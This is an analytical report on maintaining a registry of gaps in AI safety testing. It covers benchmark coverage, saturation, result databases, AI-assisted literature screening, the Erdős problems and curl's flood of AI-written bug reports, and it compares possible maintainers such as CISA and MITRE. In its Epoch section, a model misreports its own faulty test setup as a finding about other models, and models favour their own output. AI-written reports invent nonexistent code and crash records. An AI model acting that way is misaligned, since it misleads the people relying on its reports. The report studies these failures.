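*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions companies use to compare their models. It classified every question from six benchmarks by which of the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies in the EU's code it tested. Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

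The code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to which of the four main risks, so Prandi and colleagues made those links themselves. The table gives their total for each risk, and the last column gives the number of questions on the ability most central to that risk. One question can count towards several risks.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
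|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN knowledge and reasoning) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

Manipulation looks well covered only because its total includes questions on social bias and on "hallucination", a model's tendency to state false things as fact. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and are counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. The total of 844 questions for loss of control is also too high. It includes 813 on misalignment with human values, which Prandi and colleagues found mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. Excluding them leaves at most 31 questions out of almost 195,000.

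Prandi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the questions because, of the three AI models they compared, it agreed best with human experts. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation had labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and a fifth of these were labelled by more than one expert. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on tendencies, but it missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts assigned.

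These scores are good for common labels but provide little information about rare ones. If the six benchmarks contained 100 questions on evading oversight, a random sample of 597 would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any. The check therefore can't show whether Gemini would recognise such a question. The zeros are believable mainly because these benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, puzzles and bias tests, which are unlikely to include many questions about evading oversight.

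The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labelling. Prandi and colleagues started with tests that five large developers commonly cite in public reports, left out those on coding and mathematics, and picked five of the rest plus one newer exam. They did not include SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, and this omission probably makes the gap on CBRN weapons look larger than it is. An accurate registry entry would be "no questions in these six benchmarks, August 2025", since "no test exists" would be false.

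### Studies of tests made for safety

Studies that start from safety tests find fewer empty cells. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the dangers of AI agents into ten categories and rates how well existing benchmarks cover each. It rates coverage of autonomy and control "moderate-high" and coverage of environment and ecosystem risks "low". It also warns that benchmarks can lead to contradictory conclusions because they differ in what they test and how. The results in two filled cells of the same row may therefore conflict on which model is safer.

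Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, found public benchmarks for all four risks in the EU's code, including loss of control. They combined 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks into a public index and scored 18 models. Coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 answers that two AI judges both graded, 550 concerned loss of control and 6,605 manipulation.

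The AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82). But the humans graded only about 95 answers, and just five of those were on loss of control, so their perfect agreement there means very little. These figures also cover only how the judges scored answers, not which benchmark belongs to which risk, which the team decided by its own judgement.

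Emmerson and colleagues reworded each question in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace, with background documents and pressure to complete a task. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each question, scores were 15 to 37 points lower than the average. Part of that drop is automatic, because the worst of several attempts will be below average even if the wording makes no difference. But the setting clearly mattered for some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original questions and 52 in the simulated workplace.

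The team then asked 21 people to try the index. Twenty said they understood what a score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. A registry should therefore state what a test does not cover next to the test's results.

For most tests, the maintainer would have to work out those blind spots alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 state which risks they leave out. It also found that 170 test only for known problems, using prepared questions such as a fixed list of attacks. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated, which a grid would have no rows for.

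Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly on a pass or fail rate, which ignores how serious or how common a failure is. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, answered 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, and people ask for sexual content far more often. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper gives about one in 830 for sexual requests, which doesn't match its own inputs.) A maintainer could use such estimates to decide which weak cells matter most, but would have to weigh severity separately, because answering a request for help with a biological weapon could be disastrous even though such requests are rare.

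### How quickly tests stop measuring

A test can also wear out. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them general tests of ability. They calculate a saturation index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

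Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how much of that difference could be due to chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. By their method, SE is about 8 points, so R is 0.49 and S is 0.79, which they call high because it is at least 0.7. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, S would be 0.47, which they call moderate.

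By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 43% of those less than two years old. The share was 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

The exact count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32. With the ordinary formula, S in the example would be almost zero. When they tried that formula on all 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for deciding which tests to check first than for declaring a test saturated.

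Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between how long public and private benchmarks last, but their sample had only four private ones, too few to settle whether secrecy helps. Many people expect it to help, because models can't learn secret answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, which is similar to setting update triggers for a living review.

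Saturation isn't always a failure. If every model scores near the top on a valid test of a useful skill, the models have probably mastered it. On a test for a dangerous skill, the same result is a warning, and it means people can no longer rely on the test for reassurance about the next model.

Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose especially fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A registry entry from March that read "no model can do this" would have been badly wrong within eight months. Changing it to "saturated" would have hidden the fact that the standard version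 still separated the two models, so the entry would have to give the setup as well as the score.

Longer tasks can keep a test useful, but they are expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

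At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours. To rate one task of that length, METR would need a skilled person to work on it for almost seven weeks, and a reliable result would require several people and many tasks. A set of tasks ten times as long as those models can manage today would become too easy after about a year.

Work without checkable answers is even harder to measure. METR added some such tasks, including one in which models designed new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. People still have to design most of the tests that would fill the empty cells.

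### Catalogues of tests and results

To fill in the columns, a maintainer needs a list of existing tests. For years the obvious source was Papers with Code, a free website that linked AI papers to their code and ranked models on each test. One of its creators counted 1,500 rankings for more than 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera. Meta acquired the site and shut it down in July 2025. The old data are still public, but CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* notes that the live rankings and the interface that let other software read them are gone. CodeSOTA runs a competing service, so it benefits from presenting the loss as serious, but a frozen copy is little help in finding out whether this year's models have saturated a test.

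An engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and data, has been working on a revival. The engineer, who signs as Niels, uses AI agents to read papers and build the rankings. At the time of the announcement, Niels was the only person checking the results, and the site covered only high-impact papers. That is a sensible place to start, but a little-known safety test could be missing for a long time, and anyone who relied on the site would record a gap that didn't exist.

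Other researchers are trying to collect results instead of rankings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database run by the EvalEval coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The results arrived in 31 formats, and software converts each one into a standard format that includes who ran the test, on which model and with what settings.

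Those details matter because the same test can give very different results. Two groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU because they used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues also reran some published tests. In one case, they found that the official records for a model called Pythia contained blank answers, which had been scored as zero. Their own run produced real answers and low scores above zero. In a grid, the blank answers would have looked like a completed test.

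The database's rules would suit a gap registry well. Contributors may leave out details they don't know, so old results can still go in. Nobody may change an accepted record, and corrections and withdrawals appear separately. If two results conflict, both stay. But because the database accepts incomplete records, many are very incomplete. In 98% of them, the service or software that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

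Batzner and colleagues recognise the free rider problem and try to address it with automatic converters, which make contributing easier, and by offering co-authorship to people who contribute a lot.

Even a complete database of results would have no record for a risk that nobody has tested, so someone would still have to compare it with a list of risks to find the gaps. Its coverage also favors popular AI systems. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

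### Tests behind closed doors

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies commission confidential tests, including from METR. A public grid leaves these out, so some of its cells are empty even though the tests have been done. The grid can also miss gaps that a company knows about from its own work, such as a respected public test that no longer works or a way its models fail that has no row in the grid.

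The absence of a published result is hard to interpret. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Each score, from 0 to 3, measured how much detail the source gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

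The real difference is probably smaller. A developer's report scores zero on every topic it leaves out, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies nearly always included some information on it. The interviews with ten people from AI developers are more revealing. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". So an empty cell can mean that nobody ran a test, or that someone did and kept the result private.

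Outsiders can't always fill these cells. They can test a model for bias if they have access to it, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how it treated the workers who labelled its data. Just 8% of the developers' reports mentioned those workers.

Even an outsider with unusual access may be unable to publish what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, one of the three capabilities for which Bench-2-CoP found no questions. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers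 know what kinds of evidence are missing.

A registry could give such cases a separate status, such as "tested privately, evidence not public", and record who ran the test and when. The maintainer could also ask each company once a year whether it has a test for each open gap. A company could easily say "yes" without giving evidence, and doing so could make it look careful, so the maintainer should not close an entry on that answer alone. An outside assessor like METR could confirm that the test exists and roughly what it covers, without revealing the questions. Until someone does, "no public test known" is a more accurate label than "untested".

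## Whether AI systems can do the upkeep

To keep a grid of risks and tests accurate, a maintainer has to search for new tests, discard irrelevant results, read the rest, record what each test covers, and decide whether it closes a gap. AI models can already do part of this work. The best evidence comes from systematic reviews in medicine, because they involve most of the same steps and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of human reviewers.

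### Screening papers and extracting data

otto-SR is a system built on language models that screens articles, extracts data from them and assesses how likely each study is to be biased. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared it with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
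| Keeping relevant articles | 32,357 citations from five reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting irrelevant articles | The same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

otto-SR missed about 3% of the relevant articles, while the human reviewers missed about 18%. A screening decision counted as correct if it matched the one made in the original review after full-text reading.

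Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to redo and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and in a typical review it wrongly excluded none. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Two people checked the output before the new analyses, so this part tested a model working with human reviewers.

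The models in the otto-SR test may have seen the published reviews in training, which would make screening easier. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, nobody had released the system publicly as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. But otto-SR used older models such as GPT-4.1, and current ones would probably do better.

A registry would also have to screen many more irrelevant papers for each useful one. Suppose 10,000 new papers appear in a month and 20 of them affect an entry. At otto-SR's rates, the system would find 19 of the 20 but also pass on about 210 irrelevant papers. The maintainer would read about 229 papers to find those 19, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

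Overall accuracy hides this problem. In the same example, a program that rejected every paper would be 99.8% accurate. *PARIS* (2026), which presents another automated reviewing system, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4 seemed to match people on some tasks until the researchers corrected for chance agreement and the shortage of relevant papers.

Missing a relevant paper does more harm than including an irrelevant one, because someone will notice the irrelevant paper at the next stage but may never see the missed one. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) makes this argument for medical reviews. The argument is even stronger for a registry, where one missed paper can leave a solved problem marked "open" for years.

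Using two models to screen papers can reduce misses. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used models from DeepSeek and Mistral to screen each title and abstract separately. A person resolved disagreements and unclear cases. This saves a lot of reading, but the review warns that the models may fail in the same way. If both overlook a paper because it uses unusual terms, no person checks it.

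A person should therefore also check a sample of the papers that both models rejected, and the sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon mistakes. The human audits of *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for screening and extraction, covered 87 papers in one field and 90 in another. If a model made a certain mistake on 2% of papers, an audit of 87 would have about a one-in-six chance of missing it.

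Automating extraction could save the most time. Human reviewers took most of 2024 to extract the data from the 536 papers that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) uses as its reference set. A registry needs fewer details from each paper, perhaps only what a test measures, on which models, and what it leaves out. But at otto-SR's 7% error rate, a grid of 500 details would contain 35 errors.

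### Sorting things into categories

Cao and colleagues also had otto-SR judge the risk of bias in 345 studies. Agreement with the reference answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 and 0.95 with two standard checklists but 0.74 with a third, for studies of diagnostic tests. The team did not compare these scores with those of a human group. In an earlier test that *PARIS* cites, language models got 84.5% to 89.5% of such judgements right across 30 trials.

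These checklists are precise and people have used them for years, but a new registry's categories would be less settled. The AI model that Prandi and colleagues used missed about a quarter of the experts' capability labels. A model could still suggest a category for each entry, and the maintainer could correct it. A wrong category makes an entry harder to find, which is less harmful than a wrong status that could send someone to work on a solved problem.

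### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Deciding whether a partial test closes a gap takes more judgement than screening. The nearest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which in October 2026 gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

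*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depended on judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A registry that accepted the report would have recorded a problem with the setup as a weakness of the models.

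In November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model approve entries it has written.

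Work can meet most of the criteria and still fail, so "none on any task" sounds worse than it is. Epoch AI had also removed a basic charting task in October because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look difficult. None of the tasks was registry upkeep. But the best average score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, so if the rounds are comparable, any division of work between people and models will need frequent review.

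### A year of AI on the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a registry of unsolved problems. It has no control group, and many other things changed on the site at the same time, but its status changes are public.

Bloom chooses the problems and often rewrites them for clarity. Users report solutions in comments or by email. In a February 2026 copy of the site's FAQ, Bloom says the statuses are not up to date, "but that is the eventual goal", and tells readers to search the literature before putting much effort into a problem.

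The site uses more labels than "open" and "solved". Huschenbeth (2026) listed six others in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion among people translating the problems into Lean. One is "falsifiable", for a conjecture that a single counterexample could disprove. The site shows falsifiable problems in red, like open ones. People who count the open problems have to decide which labels to include, so they can get different totals from the same data.

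In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems marked "open". The solutions were already in the literature, though many people took the announcement to mean new proofs. The site listed the problems as open only because Bloom didn't know of the solutions. According to Scientific American, the search began when Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and it pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

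A model had found ten stale entries that the site's users had missed. This was very good news for the upkeep of a registry, although the announcement was embarrassing as mathematics. According to Scientific American, AI tools have helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since that October, mostly by searching the literature.

The statuses now change much faster. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, between five and six a month. An independent tracker, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, recorded 119 changes to "resolved" from January to September 2026, about 13 a month. The tracker records when the database changed, not when someone solved the problem or whether AI helped. Bloom also added a comment section in August 2025, which made it easier for people to report solutions and work together.

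AI has solved some of the problems itself. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI solved the unit distance problem the same month and three more Erdős problems by August. The number of unresolved problems has still gone from 640 to 645 since September 2025, because the database grew by 229 problems. A registry's count of open entries is therefore a poor measure of progress unless the registry also shows how many entries are new.

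### How the site checks solutions

The solution to problem 728 in January 2026 shows how the checking works. The two enthusiasts who had been wrong about problem 333 posted a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. Other users looked for an earlier solution and found none. One of the two then used another AI tool, Aristotle, to certify that the proof was logically sound. By 17 October, 313 of the 576 resolved problems had a solution in Lean.

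A Lean proof is excellent evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. If someone translates a problem wrongly, Lean can correctly verify the answer to a different question. For its set of 68 hard Erdős problems, Epoch AI had software translate the ones that had no Lean version yet. Bloom, who knows the problems, compared each translation with the original and approved the wording. A separate program then checks proofs automatically and accepts one only if it proves exactly the approved statement (*FrontierMath Erdős*).

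That step becomes hard when hundreds of proofs arrive at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which 63% were fully solved and 27% solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A registry that marked all 372 as solved on the first day would have been wrong about at least the 27% solved only in special cases.

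The Erdős database's tracker recorded one change to "resolved" between 9 September and 17 October, and none in October. Yet a quarter of the 68 hard problems had solutions by 29 October. Either most of these solutions came out after 17 October, or the database was out of date. A delay of a few weeks would be reasonable if Bloom and others were reading the proofs, but a label such as "solution claimed, not yet checked" would warn users in the meantime.

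The people who check the work may also lose interest. Quanta reports that Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because AI now can. Terence Tao, one of the site's most active contributors, has stepped away from the community to get other work done. Volunteers often check proofs because they enjoy working on the problems, so a registry may struggle to find volunteers if AI does the interesting work and only the checking is left.

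The Kourovka Notebook collects unsolved problems in group theory (the mathematics of symmetry). Its editors have published a new edition every few years since 1965, with an archive of solved problems and references to the solutions. They have time to check each solution before the next edition, and readers can cite a fixed version. But at the pace of the Erdős site in 2026, more than 400 problems would change status between editions three years apart.

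### curl and the flood of reports

AI also creates more work for maintainers. curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with billions of installations. Its small security team checks vulnerability reports, which anyone can submit, and the project used to pay for valid ones.

In 2025, people began sending AI-written reports that looked like careful research but described flaws that did not exist. The example in Daniel Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), names a function that isn't in the code and includes an invented crash record. The share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian news article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

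According to LWN, Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Stenberg banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

The worthless reports then mostly disappeared, but the workload grew. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better models probably explain the change more than the end of payments does, since almost every report now involved AI. The share of valid reports was back to normal, but their number had multiplied, and each one needed an assessment, a fix and an announcement.

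In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context. Many reports wrongly call a real bug a vulnerability, and others are duplicates. Better reports also take longer to assess, from hours to days each. For a while in October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours each, assessing ten reports a day would occupy two or three people full time.

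The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October, it has required people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg estimates that over 90% of recent submissions fell below the two highest levels of severity. The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

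Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything written by AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg replies that AI-written reports are now typically accurate, though too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The service rated 44 of them low severity (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026).

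A gap registry could go through the same two stages. At first, many submissions would describe gaps or cite papers that don't exist. Later, most might be accurate but trivial, or duplicates, and a maintainer would have to read them before rejecting them. A limit on open submissions per person would work at both stages, because it doesn't depend on detecting AI use or on people admitting to it. Public submission would suit most research gaps better than it suits software flaws, because few research gaps would help an attacker.

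### Dividing the work

A registry's maintainers could delegate a task to an AI system when errors are easy to fix and someone is likely to notice them. The table applies this test to the main steps of upkeep.

| Task | What a model can do now | What a named person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new work | Search continuously, including old and obscure papers | Choose the sources and test the search on known solutions |
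| Screening | Reject clearly irrelevant papers | Check a random sample of the rejected ones |
| Extracting details | Fill in fields, with the passage that supports each one | Check any detail that could change a status |
| Classifying | Suggest categories and possible duplicates | Decide disputed cases and change the categories |
| Checking a formal proof | Verify it in Lean | Confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem |
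| Closing or reopening an entry | Collect the evidence and draft a reason | Make the decision and sign it |

Having a model do the searching could allow more frequent checks. In the earlier example, 1,000 hours a year was enough to check each of 1,000 entries once, and 21% were stale on average. If a model did the searching and a person needed only six minutes to review its results for each entry, the same hours would allow ten checks of each entry a year, and the stale share would fall to about 2.5%.

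That figure assumes the model eventually finds every solution. If 5% of solutions are of a kind it never finds, about 4% of the entries would be stale after four years for that reason alone, however often it searched. A random check of 100 "open" entries would reveal such errors only if a specialist searched without the model. If none of the 100 had been solved, the true stale share would probably be below 3%, provided the specialist's search was reliable.

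A named person must be responsible for each decision on status. If EG-112 is marked "closed" and a laboratory disagrees, the laboratory needs someone who can explain the decision and change it. Because that person's reputation is at stake, they also have a reason to read the evidence before signing. But a maintainer who has to approve 50 drafts a day is unlikely to check each one properly, so the registry would have to limit the number of drafts its models propose to what its maintainers have time to read.

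## Who should maintain a registry: candidates and arguments

If a named person signs every decision on an entry's status, someone must employ that person, or at least give them the authority to decide. The fullest debate over who should do this concerns CVE, the numbered list of software flaws that MITRE runs with money from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. After CVE nearly lost its funding in April 2025, CISA, a new foundation, a think tank and two members of Congress proposed different arrangements, and Europe built two databases of its own.

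The table compares seven kinds of maintainer. The last two columns are judgements about a registry of AI safety gaps, based mostly on how similar projects have fared.

| Maintainer | Example | What could end the upkeep | Which gaps it might neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | NIST, with the National Vulnerability Database | Budget cuts or new political priorities | Those that matter mainly abroad |
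| Contracted nonprofit | MITRE, with CVE | The sponsor lets the contract lapse | Those the contract doesn't mention |
| Industry consortium | The companies that help to expand ATLAS | Members lose interest or fall out | Those that embarrass members |
| Independent foundation | The CVE Foundation, if it took over CVE | Donors leave | Those that donors care little about |
| University group | The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository | A grant ends or a key researcher moves | Those that won't lead to a paper |
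| Volunteers | OWASP's project teams | People get tired | Those that are dull to check |
| Intergovernmental body | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Member states disagree | Those a member state would rather not discuss |

### A government agency

CISA wants the government to stay in charge of CVE. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, argues that national cyber defence is impossible without a reliable, government-led system for identifying vulnerabilities. In its 2025 strategy, CISA says it distrusts private control because a software company that discloses a flaw helps its customers but may lose sales and reputation, so it has a reason to disclose less. CISA compares software to cars, aircraft and medicines, whose makers already answer to the government for safety. An agency can also pay for a public good out of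 taxes, which avoids the free rider problem.

Andersen adds that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security. That is a good argument against giving CVE to a software company, but a nonprofit foundation has no shareholders. CISA's other objection, that foundations can be unstable and swayed by large contributors, does apply to them. But CISA is already CVE's only funder, so the same objection applies to its own role.

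The main argument against an agency is that its priorities can change quickly. CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* reports that CISA fired nearly 200 workers when the government shut down in October 2025, after months of other cuts. Even a stable agency can do the work badly. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that an inspector general found NIST processed new vulnerabilities inefficiently, duplicated other agencies' work and did too little to involve the database's users.

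CISA's best defense is its record. According to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response, said in August 2026 that the agency and its parent department had kept CVE running without a lapse for more than 26 years. The department only opened in 2003, so earlier sponsors deserve some of the credit. Still, the rival plans for CVE have no record to compare with it.

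### The attempt to write CISA's role into law

A law could make an agency's commitment harder to drop. In 2026, House Democrats Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the yearly defence bill that would formally establish CVE within CISA's parent department. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member and former CISA official, analysed the amendment for the security company runZero.

The board now has 21 full members and three liaisons, and CISA holds three of the 24 seats. Members serve until they choose to leave, and some have been there since 1999. The amendment would replace this with a board of at most 15 that actually governs the program. Up to seven seats would be permanent, including one each for CISA and NIST. CISA's director would appoint everyone else, for initial terms of three or five years, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On a full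 board, CISA would therefore choose or hold at least nine of the 15 seats. The amendment would also let CISA keep unspent CVE money after the financial year ends and accept contributions from abroad.

Beardsley likes the idea of a board with real power, because the present one can't make MITRE update its website or demand better data. But explicit US control might encourage other countries to build their own numbering systems. Beardsley counters that many countries work happily with NASA, which is just as plainly a US agency.

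CISA's Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but warned against rules that specify too closely how the program must work. As an example, she cited the pilot that lets AI companies issue CVE numbers. The program may need to bring AI experts into its leadership, and a law that fixed the board's membership could make that harder. A gap registry would have the same problem if its founding documents listed categories or qualifications that later became outdated.

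The amendment had not passed the House by August. Beardsley reports that the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may vote on, included the amendment in its debate plan on 29 June, but the House voted down the whole plan the next day. According to Government Executive, the committee did not select the amendment for the floor, so it got no vote in July. The accounts may differ because the committee dropped the amendment from a second plan. Beardsley found no mention of CVE in the Senate's version.

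The two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and people were still trying to add provisions in the autumn. On 2 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such attempt, on a different subject, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. But a provision that neither chamber has passed is unlikely to be added at that stage.

### A contracted nonprofit

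The sponsor pays the nonprofit under a contract and sets general goals, while the nonprofit's specialists decide what each entry contains. CVE and ATT&CK therefore have paid staff who have no security product to sell. The arrangement also makes it somewhat harder for a politician who dislikes an entry to pressure the person who wrote it.

A maintainer's distance from its sponsor offers little protection if the sponsor wants to replace it. CISA's 2025 strategy for CVE did not mention MITRE. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who wondered whether CISA planned to take over running the program itself. CISA and MITRE renegotiated their contract a few months later, but outsiders still can't read it.

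A nonprofit with several registries may also maintain the best-known one and neglect the rest. In an OWASP mailing list discussion that began with *CISA vision for the CVE program* (Johansson, 2025), Christian Folini described CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, as underdeveloped and somewhat outdated. Folini works on a free web firewall that detects such patterns, so he needs an up-to-date list of them. This is only one user's opinion, but nobody in the discussion disagreed, and CAPEC is much closer to a registry of attack classes than CVE is.

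A better contract could deal with most of this. The sponsor could publish it, name every registry it covers, pay for several years at a time and promise a year's notice before ending it. The contract could also require MITRE, or whoever held it, to hand over the data, software and name to a successor.

### An industry consortium

Technology companies know a great deal about where their systems fail, and many could easily afford to pay for a registry. The best analysis of why they might not, or should not, is *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025) point out that a company that pays for CVE also helps competitors that pay nothing. It would be worse if paying did give a company an advantage, because that would probably mean the money had distorted the records.

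They worry less about funding from companies that use the records to defend themselves, since these companies mainly want the records to be accurate. By this reasoning, a bank or a hospital group would make a better sponsor than a software vendor. In AI safety, insurers and companies that buy AI systems would make better sponsors than the laboratories that build them. But buyers of AI have little use for many of the entries, such as an unsolved question about how small neural networks generalise.

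Not everyone in the industry wants to control the CVE program. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by the technology coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, supports CISA's plans and mainly asks the agency to publish milestones and measurable results.

AI companies could still help without deciding the status of entries. Software companies already contribute to CVE by paying their own staff to write records, and AI companies could likewise report failed tests and pay into a common fund. If OpenAI disputed an entry about its models, someone who works for neither OpenAI nor its competitors should settle the dispute.

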